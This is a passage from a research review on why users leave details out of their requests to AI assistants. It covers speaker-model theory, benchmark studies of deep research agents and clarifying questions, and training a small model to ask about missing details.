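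Milli and Dragan proved a ranking that holds in any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff. If U is that payoff, with the human listed first, then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

A pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so a literal robot can't do better with that human. By the proof's definition, a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. A literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with that human. A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

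The data-folder example fits this ranking if egocentric users take the place of literal humans. These are the average costs per user, including the users who state their wish and so cost nothing:

| What the assistant assumes | Informative users | Egocentric users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users are informative, so it deletes | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Users are egocentric, so it asks | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Mistaking egocentric users for informative ones adds 2.65 per user, nearly ten times as much as the opposite mistake, which adds 0.28.

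But the ranking alone doesn't show which assumption is better to make, because the loss is lower for informative users under either one. Suppose each question adds a loss of 4 instead of 1. Asking then leads to an average loss of 2.10 per informative user and 3.40 per egocentric user, while deleting without asking still leads to 0.25 and 3.50. The ranking still holds, but wrongly assuming that a user is egocentric now adds 1.85 to the loss, while wrongly assuming that a user is informative adds only 0.10. An assistant that is unsure about its users should then delete without asking unless more than about 95% of them are egocentric.

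### Testing the assumption on people

Milli and Dragan also tested literal and pedagogic robots on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved around a colored grid. Each of three colors was either safe or carried a point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn whatever points the learner later earned. These people often visited several safe colors and sometimes looped over them, apparently to show that the colors were safe.

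The robots had to guess the rules from the routes. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better than the literal one with simulated teachers who behaved exactly as the model assumed.

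One reason may be that not everyone taught in the way the pedagogic model predicts. The literal model was the better fit for 90% of the people who weren't teaching, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those who were. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% behaved pedagogically, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

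That can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too. This is the most worrying result for anyone designing an assistant, since the model came from good research on how people teach and its settings were chosen to match these people's behavior. However, the evidence is limited to routes on a small grid, and people may be better or worse at teaching with words.

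### Better models of the user

An assistant could use a mixture of speaker models instead of choosing one. In the data-folder example, this works perfectly if the assistant knows the share of egocentric users and how often they leave things out. With real people, Milli and Dragan found that an even mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' routes far better than either model alone. But a robot using the mixture was no better at guessing the rules. They report that estimating how pedagogic each person was didn't help either.

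They explain this by showing that a model can be better at predicting behavior but worse for inferring goals. Suppose three of nine users want A and six want B. A third of each group sends the same vague message, so it comes from one user who wants A and two who want B. In an accurate speaker model, both groups are equally likely to be vague. If the assistant uses this model but believes that A and B are equally common, it infers a 50% chance of each from the vague message. If it keeps that belief but uses a less accurate speaker model, in which people who want B are twice as likely to be vague, it infers a two-in-three chance of B, which is correct.

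The inaccurate model does better here only because its error offsets a wrong belief about how common the goals are. With the right starting belief, the accurate model would also reach two in three. Improving the speaker model can therefore make an assistant worse if its other beliefs are wrong. Those beliefs can matter as much as the speaker model. If at least 69% of users, rather than half, wanted their raw files kept, even an assistant that assumed everyone was informative should ask.

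The assistant could also learn about each user separately. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a new user is egocentric, which is just enough to make it ask about the raw files. If the user says the files must stay, that chance rises to about 61%, because egocentric users are 14 times as likely as informative users to want the files kept without saying so. If the user says to delete them, the chance stays at 10%, because an informative user who wanted them deleted would have sent the same short request. If the user mentions the raw files without being asked, the chance falls to about 3%.

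At 3%, the assistant would stop asking this user about raw files. One careful message seems too little evidence for that, because a person's egocentrism varies. Horton and Keysar's speakers adjusted to the listener only when they had time, and a user who wrote one message carefully may rush the next. An assistant that never asks also has trouble learning, because it discovers its mistakes only if the user notices them.

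People change how they interpret a speaker when they learn that the speaker is unreliable. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, describe an experiment by Grodner and Sedivy (2011) in which listeners followed instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". Listeners usually infer from "tall" that there is also a short cup. They showed no sign of this inference when they had heard that the speaker had an impairment affecting language and the speaker also misnamed objects and gave needless detail. In a later study, the speaker's behavior alone seemed to be enough to prevent the inference.

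In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models adjust in this way. Two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa, gave instructions for building with blocks. Each left out a color or a number in 12 of 20 instructions. With Pia, the builder could always fill the gap by copying the previous step, but with Lisa this worked only 4 times out of 12. The builder earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. Once a builder knows the speakers, it should guess with Pia and ask Lisa, because copying the previous step with Lisa loses about 3 points on average, while asking and then building correctly gains a net 5.

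| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models asked Lisa many more questions than Pia. Yet in a separate test, all three reported less confidence after Lisa's incomplete instructions than after Pia's. The difference was largest for GPT-5.1, which asked almost no questions, and very small for Claude. In a similar task, people who asked at least one question did so after 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's, even though nobody answered them. The models also reported that Lisa left out more than Pia did, though both left out the same amount and differed only in whether the builder could safely fill the gaps. The results show that an assistant can detect an unreliable speaker without changing what it does, but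 these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

An assistant that knows nothing about a user could draw weaker conclusions from silence. One way is to take the square root of the probability that a user who wants the files kept would say nothing. That probability rises from 5% to about 22%, and the chance that the user wants the files kept rises from 5% to 18%, which is enough to make the assistant ask. The square root is arbitrary, but it protects against an overconfident speaker model.

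Human listeners also seem to discount some omissions. Wu and Cai describe a study by Fairchild and colleagues (2020) in which a speaker looked in a refrigerator and mentioned the bananas and apples but not the pears. People were about twice as likely to attribute the omission to inability if the speaker was non-native. But an assistant shouldn't rely on cues like this to identify egocentric users, because a fluent expert may leave out more than a beginner if more of the task seems obvious to the expert.

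### When an assistant assumes too little

Inferring nothing from what users leave out also causes problems. If all users are informative, an assistant that always asks about the raw files will be told to delete them 20 times out of 21. It would also have reason to ask about duplicates, subfolders, file names and anything else the user might care about but didn't mention. *CLAIM* (2026), which describes a method for deciding when to ask, warns that unnecessary questions interrupt people and make an assistant worse to use. In the block-building game, Gemini lost nearly 60 points per session by asking Pia questions, although it could have copied the previous step every time.

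These drawbacks may grow as the assistant asks more questions. A user who has answered "delete them" 20 times may stop reading the question, and then asking no longer protects a user who wants to keep the files.

An assistant that interprets requests too literally also misses some of what informative users tell it. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) reports simulations in which language learners struggled when a speaker relied on implied meaning, but did much better if they had a model of how that speaker chose words. Even sophisticated listeners benefited from explicit language when they understood the words slightly differently from the speaker.

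The literal listener that CLIPS outperformed and the literal robot that Milli and Dragan argue for are literal in different senses, so the two results are compatible. The literal listener ignored what the person was trying to do, so it might bring one key when the person needed two. The literal robot still inferred the person's goal from their behavior, but did not assume that the person was trying to teach it. An assistant can follow both results by using everything it knows about a user's goal while being slow to assume that the user meant something by leaving a detail out.

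The assistant can also make mistakes easier to correct. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that when users could easily correct an answer, REVOIR often estimated no benefit from asking first. Suppose the assistant moves the raw files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them, and having to restore them is a loss of 2 for the user. Even if every user is egocentric, the average loss from moving the files without asking is then about 0.8, which is less than the loss from asking. The speaker model no longer affects the choice, as long as the user notices that the files are missing before the recovery folder is emptied.

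## What people leave out of requests to language models

The rates in the data-folder example were invented. To measure the real rates, a researcher would need to know what users wanted, but a log of requests contains only what they typed. In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers worked around this by writing out the missing details themselves or by looking at what users added after a disappointing answer.

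### Questions about photographs

*What Users Leave Unsaid*, the source of the ceiling-hook question, began with 86,052 questions that people had posted with pictures on nine Korean websites. It kept 653 of them, after dropping those that were unsuitable, didn't depend on the picture, or were already answered well by three older models. GPT-5.1 wrote an explicit version of each, as it did for the ceiling-hook question. Another model scored the answers to both versions against a short checklist. A smaller test used 100 English questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

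| Model | Korean, original | Korean, explicit | English, original | English, explicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% | 44.4% | 47.6% |

Explicit wording helped every model, and it helped slightly more than web search did. With search, GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original Korean questions. A question like "How do I do this?" contains nothing specific to search for.

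But these gains reflect only some of what users left out. GPT-5.1 worked from the question, the picture and a web search, so anyone who recognized what the picture showed could have supplied most of what it added. One person asked whether there were more baby dragons than the three in a screenshot, and the explicit version names the game, *Genshin Impact*, and the character who sets the task. A model that recognizes the game doesn't need to be told its name, which may be why the smallest model gained most in Korean. A wish that appears in neither the words nor the picture, such as keeping the ceiling intact, is missing from both versions, so the experiment can't show how leaving it out affects the answers.

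The people who posted these questions were also writing for other people. Visitors to a gaming forum usually know which game they are looking at, and a poster who writes "this" beside a photograph that every reader can see is not being egocentric. The researchers also favored questions that had an accepted answer or had attracted a lot of interest, so many of the questions were probably complete enough for their original readers and became underspecified only when somebody gave them to a model.

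### What researchers added on a later try

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied three junior researchers who used DR Tulu for two weeks on questions from their own work. DR Tulu is a deep research agent, which runs many searches and then writes a long report with citations. When a report wasn't what a participant wanted, they revised the question and sent it again. Each attempt had to be a complete new question because the agent couldn't continue a conversation.

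Of 203 questions revised in this way, 176 gained information that the first version lacked. Of those, 45% gained a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37% gained a precise technical term, and 33% gained a preference about the answer, such as criteria for a comparison; some gained more than one. These figures don't measure how many questions are incomplete to begin with, because they exclude every question that got a satisfactory answer the first time.

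To measure the effect of these omissions, Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests, or made them vague, then scored the resulting reports against the original questions. On ResearchQA, a test with questions from 75 academic fields, removing all three kinds at once cut DR Tulu's average score from 0.79 to 0.29, where 1 means the report covered everything it should. GPT-5.4 with the same search tools fell from 0.61 to 0.22. Leaving out only the scope or only the technical terms usually lowered scores too, but leaving out only preferences often made little difference.

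One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people who cough up blood, and its score halved. But removing details had no significant effect on how often the cited documents supported a report's claims. The user therefore gets a well-sourced report on a related question and can't tell from the citations that it's the wrong question.

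Under Bayes' rule, inferring what a user wants from a vaguer request depends more on prior beliefs about what people want. The agents' searches fit this description. When details were missing, fewer of the search words came from the user's question and more had no visible source, which suggests that those words came from the agent's training.

Wen and colleagues also sorted the replies by whether the agent asked for the missing information, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. These are the results for questions stripped of all three kinds of detail, on two of the tests:

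| Agent | Test | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

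Answering without acknowledging that a request is missing details isn't always a mistake. When the words "moderate-to-severe" were removed from a question about treating eczema, DR Tulu's report still got full marks. And if an agent can't hold a conversation, asking a clarifying question leaves the user with no report.

Reports that stated an assumption usually lost more points than reports that showed no awareness of a gap in the request. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents tended to notice only the worst gaps, where any guess was likely to be wrong. The scores also don't count how a stated assumption helps the reader, who can see in the first paragraph that the report is about the wrong patients.

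### Corrections in real conversations

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of trouble in two large collections of English conversations with OpenAI models, WildChat and Bing Chat. It compared these with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person plays the assistant and another asks for things like hotel bookings. A language model labeled each message, and its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own.

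People talking to a model corrected it or restated their request in about 23% of their messages, compared with about 7% for people talking to a human assistant. Some WildChat users also gave up on a conversation and started again. Among sessions from returning users, 10.7% repeated or corrected a request from the previous half hour.

Such corrections also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the chance of one was 12% at the start of a conversation but 30% right after another correction. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding. An early misunderstanding may well cause later ones, but harder tasks would also produce several corrections in a row, even if none of them led to the next.

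A correction doesn't prove that the request left something out. A user who writes "I meant JavaScript, not Python" may never have mentioned a language, or may have asked for JavaScript and got Python anyway.

Shaikh and colleagues report that models were three times less likely than humans to ask for or offer clarification. The humans in that comparison were the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of messages, against 2% for the models. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their messages, though a hotel booking may need less clarification than the requests people bring to a chatbot. These assistants differed from the models mainly in asking follow-up questions much more often and in rarely answering more than the user had asked (5% of their messages, against 45% for the models).

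It may be hard for an assistant to spot an incomplete request by reading it. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict from a user's message alone whether the next one would be a correction, a clarification or a follow-up. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.61. Part of the difficulty is that the outcome also depends on the assistant's reply, which the model couldn't see. But we would also expect a low score if the wording gives little sign of missing requirements.

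RIFTS tests whether assistants ask questions at the right time, using a model's most confident predictions to decide which cases call for a question. The assistants tested, which are now old, asked one in only about 2% of those cases. However, because the test relies on these predictions, an assistant gets no credit for simply answering "What causes tailbone pain?"

Medical studies show more clearly how much can go wrong when people use a capable model, because researchers can choose the right answer in advance. In a University of Oxford study, models given complete descriptions of ten conditions identified them 95% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. When people discussed the same kinds of cases with the models, the conditions were identified less than 35% of the time. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing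 yourself*, written by one of the researchers, reports that people who used chatbots did worse than those who relied on their usual sources. The models are old, and omissions can't explain the whole drop, since people can also misread or ignore a good answer.

### A puzzle with GPT-4.1

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) adapted the old matching task for a person and a language model. The director saw a pattern of four tiles and typed instructions to the matcher, who chose from 24 similar tiles. Forty people each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1, half of them as directors and half as matchers. For half the pairs, the director also received a picture of the matcher's board after each message.

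Pairs completed more puzzles correctly when the director could see the board, but they didn't improve from one puzzle to the next in either condition. When human directors could see the board, they used fewer words as they went along, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's directors had, but they didn't when they couldn't see it. GPT-4.1 kept repeating full descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" long after a shorter name would have been enough.

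Directors who couldn't see the board tried to be precise. One described a tile's spiral as clockwise and starting from the center. Others adopted the ID numbers that GPT-4.1 used for the tiles and typed instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". Poelitz and colleagues compare this with a conceptual pact, though here the person did nearly all of the adapting. Their use of the IDs is also good evidence that people will change how they write for a machine when they know what it can use.

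Pairs without a shared view corrected and questioned each other less than pairs with one, although they had more to clarify. This was partly due to GPT-4.1. When one person asked, "is that right?", it replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next tile.

In another exchange, a director asked for a tile with horizontal lines and then told GPT-4.1 to rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the director asked for the same tile in almost the same words and had to correct the model again. Poelitz and colleagues treat this as the model failing to remember a repair. But the director also left out the rotation a second time, after seeing that it was needed, perhaps because a human partner would have remembered it. The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, so it is better evidence that such exchanges can happen than of how common they are.

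### How a request differs from a laboratory description

People who type can revise a message before sending it, and although they can't watch the listener's face, they soon get a reply. If a wrong answer takes ten seconds to read and one line to correct, it makes sense to send a rough request and see what comes back. The same habit wastes much more time with an agent that runs a long search and returns a long report.

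An assistant is also an unusual listener, because experience with people is a poor guide to what information it has. People's knowledge tends to come in familiar combinations, so a colleague who knows the company's accounting rules probably also knows which spreadsheet is due on Friday. An assistant may have more information about the rules than the colleague does but none about the spreadsheet.

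A third difference is that a person asking for help has to decide what they want, and may not have finished deciding when they ask. In nearly every experiment on speakers, the experimenter makes that decision for them by telling the director which object to describe or the speaker which meaning to convey.

### Why the details are missing

A request might therefore lack something the assistant needs for any of several reasons. Each implies something different about what the user could have said before sending the request, and about what would help.

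| Reason for the omission | Before sending the request, the user | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egocentrism | Knows the detail but hasn't thought about what the assistant lacks | A reminder to consider the assistant's position |
| Saving effort | Knows that the assistant lacks the detail but doesn't bother to type it | Making a wrong answer more costly, or typing easier |
| Overestimating the assistant | Expects the assistant to work it out | Seeing it guess wrong |
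| Not knowing what the assistant lacks | Believes the assistant already has the detail | Showing what the assistant can see |
| No settled goal | Couldn't supply the detail yet | Seeing a draft or some options |

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that people often turn to an assistant while their aims are still vague, but phrase the request as if it were a finished instruction. Someone who asks for tips on being more productive may be burnt out without realizing it. The assistant then produces something polished, and the user may settle for it without making the choices the assistant made for them.

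Jo and colleagues object to methods, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, that treat the user's goal as hidden but fixed. Their objection is more basic than the problem of egocentric speakers, because if the user hasn't decided what they want, a better speaker model won't help, and a clarifying question may get an answer that the user makes up on the spot. But their position paper relies mostly on other people's evidence and doesn't establish how many requests come from undecided users. They also accept that users save effort, and that users overestimate assistants in some ways and underestimate them in others.

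The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study provide some evidence on these explanations. When they added a technical term later, they may have only learned it from the first report, in which case egocentrism and laziness would not explain some of the 37%. Limits on scope are different, because someone studying a particular country usually knows that from the start. Saving effort is a weak explanation for those omissions, since leaving out a few words could mean rewriting the question and reading another long report. But people do sometimes choose what is easiest now even if it makes more work later.

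Overestimating machines can't fully explain what people leave out either, because people also write "How do I remove this?" to each other. But people do treat machines differently. *IJHCS article published!* (2023) announces a study in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* that compares how people refer to things when talking to a person and to a computer. Speakers were more egocentric when they saw the computer as more of a tool than a partner. Overestimation is a poor explanation for this, since someone who sees the computer as a tool presumably expects it to infer less and should spell out more. The result makes more sense if people don't think of a tool as having a point of view to consider.

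People may also put less effort into resolving confusion with a machine. Corti and Gillespie (2016) found that people were less likely to try to clear up a misunderstanding when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent, as Abbaschian (2026) notes in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*. This is consistent with the frequent corrections that Shaikh and colleagues counted if conversations with models contain many more misunderstandings than conversations between people, and people let a larger share of them pass. In that case, counting corrections would underestimate how often requests go wrong.

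The puzzle experiment is the best evidence that people leave things out partly because they don't know what the model lacks, since directors who knew they couldn't see the board chose their words carefully. But the experiment has the same limit as Hawkins and colleagues' game with curtains. Both made such gaps apparent to participants, and most interfaces don't.

A simple study could better separate these explanations. Before sending a request, users would privately list everything they wanted from the answer and mark what they thought the assistant already knew or could work out. Anything they added later but hadn't listed would point to an unsettled goal. Anything they listed and marked as known but left out of the request would point to a mistaken belief about the assistant. The remaining omissions would come from egocentrism or saving effort, and reminding half of the users of the assistant's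 perspective would help tell those two apart. Because writing the list might make people more careful, a comparison group would have to send requests without writing one.

Until someone runs such a study, it would be wrong to call all of these omissions egocentric. How an assistant should interpret an omission depends on its cause. A user who is saving effort will tend to drop the details that matter least, so an omission is some evidence that the detail is unimportant, whereas an egocentric user drops what seems obvious, which may be the most important detail. Asking works in both cases, but a user who hasn't decided what they want may find two rough drafts more useful than a question.

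### Agents that write from their own point of view

Agents make a similar mistake when they reply to users. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models work on research and business projects for a scripted requester. The agents read papers, ran simulations and kept notes, but the requester saw only their replies. In one reply, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a result matched "R07's stated failure mode". R07 was the number of a paper in an index that the requester had never seen.

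Another model took the requester's place, listed the questions a reader would need answered, and looked for the answers in the reply and in everything the requester had seen before. A reply failed if it left any of these questions open, didn't answer the request, or was in the wrong language. The failure rate was 54% across 480 replies, ranging from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. The measure is imperfect, but it agreed with the majority of five human judges about as well as individual judges did.

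Of the failed replies, 46% referred to material the requester hadn't seen, and 42% used a label the agent had made up. More than half of those labels had first appeared in the agent's own notes, stored memory or commands. Gann's speakers had relied on routine phrases in a similar way. Failures were most common after long stretches of work, when the requester had missed the most.

Telling the agents that the user had seen only the conversation lowered the failure rate only from 52% to 50%. Damen and colleagues' speakers had likewise mentioned the hidden shape just after identifying what their listener could see. The rate fell to 43% when a message gave the agents concrete requirements, such as answering the request first and defining every name the user hadn't seen. It fell to 36% when a second model, which could look up names like R07 in the agent's records, rewrote the finished replies to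 meet the same requirements.

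## Training an assistant to ask for what is missing

Language models rarely ask about missing details on their own, but they can learn to. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask people about the pictures they wanted and rewarded it for the missing details it recovered.

### What a question is worth

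One of their examples is a user who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalog, the table probably matters more. M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the improvement the assistant can expect from hearing the answer:

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

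Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question, *o* is the user's answer, *y* is the result the assistant produces, and U(y) is how good that result is for the user. E is an average over everything the assistant considers possible, and max_y means the assistant picks the result with the highest average. The first term is how well the assistant can expect to do if it asks and then acts on the answer, and the second is how well it can expect to do if it acts without asking.

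Suppose the user is equally likely to want oak or pine, and the picture is worth 10 to them with the right wood and 4 with the wrong wood. An assistant that picks one without asking gets 7 on average, while one that asks gets 10, so the question is worth 3. If the right food adds 1 to the picture's value, and pancakes and toast are equally likely, asking about the food is worth 0.5.

The formula uses the assistant's own probabilities. An assistant that is 99% sure the table should be oak expects a value of 9.94 without asking, so it values the question at 0.06, even if half of the people who send this request want pine. A confident assistant therefore doesn't ask, and the formula doesn't correct misplaced confidence.

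The formula also leaves out the user's effort in answering. The REVOIR system weighs each question's value against that effort, but M R and colleagues limited the number of questions instead. And the formula treats every question as the last one before acting, although some are useful mainly because they lead to a better question. The answer to "What is the picture for?" may not settle any detail, but it leads the assistant to ask about the table. Partly for this reason, M R and colleagues trained the model on whole conversations rather than single questions.

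### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

The researchers started with people's detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into details, rated the importance of each detail from 0 to 1, and wrote a yes-or-no question to check for it. The researchers then hid between 1 and 15 details, and a model wrote a natural request containing only the rest.

One photograph shows a yellow caution sign on a pole. The request kept 14 details, including the sign's diamond shape and two birds on a nearby light pole. It left out eight, including the blue sky, a tree, and the black horse and buggy on the sign. The researchers chose which details to hide at random, but gave important ones a higher chance. The horse and buggy, rated 0.9 for importance, was 1.8 times as likely to be hidden first as the tree, rated 0.5.

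Another language model played the user. It had the full description but was instructed to answer only what the assistant asked, one detail at a time, and to deflect questions that were too open. If the description didn't cover something, the simulated user said it had no preference.

When the questions ended, the assistant wrote its own description of the picture. A judge model then used the yes-or-no questions to check which hidden details were in it, and the assistant's reward was

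reward = hidden details recovered ÷ details hidden

For each request, the assistant held 32 separate conversations. Training reinforced its behavior in conversations that scored above the average for that request and discouraged its behavior in those that scored below. Guessing a detail that is obvious from the request tends to raise all 32 scores, so training reinforces it only slightly. Training gives more reinforcement to a question that uncovers something the other conversations missed.

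The reward is simpler than the formula because every hidden detail counts equally, so an assistant gains as much by recovering the tree as by recovering the horse and buggy. M R and colleagues found that scoring by importance ranked the assistants in the same order, but the importance ratings were a language model's estimates, not the users' own.

They tested the assistant, Qwen3-8B, on 78 descriptions that it hadn't seen in training. With a patient simulated user who answered every question, it recovered this share of the hidden details:

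| Assistant | No questions | One question per hidden detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| After training | 13.6% | 78.2% |

Without asking questions, the trained assistant did no better than the untrained one, so the improvement came from asking, not from guessing what people usually want. It also did not come from tricking the simulated user into giving everything away. In a check of 667 answers, the simulated user revealed only about 1% of the disclosed hidden details without being asked. But many questions were fairly broad, and 31% of the answers contained two or more hidden details.

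### Stopping too early

In another test, the assistant decided when to stop asking questions, and could ask up to twice as many as there were hidden details. The untrained assistant rarely asked anything. M R and colleagues had also trained a second assistant with impatient users. Both trained assistants asked more than the untrained one, but still stopped too early. Compared with when they had to ask one question per hidden detail, they got answers to between 0.45 and 4.78 fewer questions on average and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

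This is weaker evidence against the method than it may seem, because the training never covered when to stop asking. In every training conversation, the assistant asked as many questions as there were hidden details, unless the user lost patience first, so it had no chance to learn that one more question would have helped.

Training with impatient users didn't help either. M R and colleagues had expected it to teach the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first. But when tested with impatient users, the assistant trained this way recovered 65.9% of hidden details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. This may be partly because all details earned the same reward, which gave the assistant no particular reason to start with the most important one.

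Larger models can also stop early. Huang and colleagues tested several, including GPT-5, on problems with a known set of missing facts. When the models had to say how many facts a logic problem lacked, they almost never said it was complete. But when two facts were missing, their guesses were too low more than four times as often as they were too high. The models also struggled to say which facts they needed. When two were missing, no model picked a smallest set of facts that would be sufficient more than 40% of the time, and telling the models how many to pick helped only a little.

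Knowing when to stop asking is hard partly because the number of questions needed depends on the answers. Suppose the assistant knows that an animal can swim, so it could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If the assistant asks whether it has gills and the answer is yes, it must be the shark. If it's the turtle, the assistant also has to find out that it lays eggs and has no feathers. An assistant that expects one question to be enough will stop too soon when the animal is the turtle.

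In the logic problems, models that asked for a needed fact only on their second question were, surprisingly, nearly as likely to end up with enough information as those that did so on their first. Models also often recovered more information from the same number of questions when they spread them over several turns, since each answer could guide the next question. But a person may prefer one message with four questions to four interruptions. Huang and colleagues treated every question as equally burdensome, and acknowledge that real ones differ in effort, delay, invasiveness and risk.

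These problems don't include egocentric users. For the logic problems, a program supplied the correct value of any fact the model requested, so unclear answers can't explain the models' failures there. An assistant that talks to real people has to deal with unclear answers as well as the difficulty these models had. Newer models may well be better at both.

### Trying the assistant on people

M R and colleagues also tested their assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions. In each session, a person saw a photograph, wrote a request for a picture that matched it, and answered the assistant's questions one at a time. Each person did three sessions with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. Both assistants asked a question every turn, for up to 15 turns, so the person decided when to stop.

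| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in image similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares a picture generated from the person's first request with one generated after the questions. A model scored how closely each resembled the photograph, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The trained assistant's questions improved the score almost twice as much, but both improvements are small. M R and colleagues also accept that a higher score may not mean a more satisfied user. The trained assistant had no detectable advantage when people answered only one question or none, which again suggests that its advantage came from the questions.

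People answered fewer questions from the trained assistant but read and wrote more words, so it is hard to say whether they did less work. Their sessions were shorter, but some of the time saved may have been waiting time, because the untrained assistant generated about twice as much text per session, most of it hidden reasoning.

M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they felt they had communicated enough. If so, the trained assistant may have got them to that point sooner, though its longer questions may also have tired them. The feeling of having said enough is unreliable, since people in the experiments on ambiguous phrases often felt understood when they weren't.

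The people in this study probably said more than most users do. Half of their first requests were at least 74 words long, they could look at the photograph throughout, and they could earn a bonus for a good match. An assistant might help more with a request like "How do I remove this?" because more is missing, but the person who typed it might have less patience for questions. The study also compared the trained assistant, a small model, only with its untrained version, so it doesn't show how much the method would improve a leading model.

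### What random omissions teach about silence

In their conclusion, M R and colleagues write that people's omissions "are not random" and that we often leave out what seems obvious. Their training requests don't follow that pattern, because the researchers chose which details to hide at random, with a higher chance of hiding the important ones.

Someone who wants a caution sign with a horse and buggy on it will almost certainly mention the horse and buggy, because they make the sign unusual. They are much more likely to leave out the blue sky. Yet the horse and buggy were more likely to be hidden than the sky.

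A model trained on randomly shortened requests could misjudge what users want when they leave a detail out. Suppose half of the people who ask for a caution sign want a symbol on it, and the rest want it blank and don't mention symbols. If those who want a symbol leave it out of their request 40% of the time, as they might in the shortened requests, there is a 29% chance that a person who doesn't mention a symbol wants one. If real users leave it out only 5% of the time, the chance is about 5%, and the model would waste a question by asking them whether they want one.

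With obvious details, the model may fail to ask when it should. A person who doesn't mention the sky may have a particular one in mind and assume anyone would imagine the same one. Asking is worthwhile if the model would imagine a different one. The importance ratings don't show when this is the case, because they measure how much a detail affects the picture, not how likely two people are to imagine it differently.

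The simulated user's "no preference" answers could mislead a model more seriously. The simulated user gives this answer about anything missing from the full description, which assumes that whoever wrote the description was an informative speaker. This does little harm with photographs, because the writers tried to cover everything visible, but it would be riskier for ordinary tasks. Even a thorough account of how someone wants a ceiling hook removed might not mention keeping the ceiling intact, because the writer takes that for granted. If the assistant asked about the ceiling, the simulated user would say it had no preference, and the assistant would learn to stop asking.

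Every training request also lacked at least one detail, so the assistant couldn't learn that some requests need no questions.

The results with real people suggest that these problems weren't severe for pictures. People wrote their own requests, leaving out whatever they naturally would, and the trained assistant still asked better questions than the untrained one. Training also barely changed what the assistant guessed without asking, so it doesn't seem to have learned strong new assumptions about what people mean when they leave something out. But someone asking for help with their own files has far more unstated background to take for granted than someone copying a photograph.

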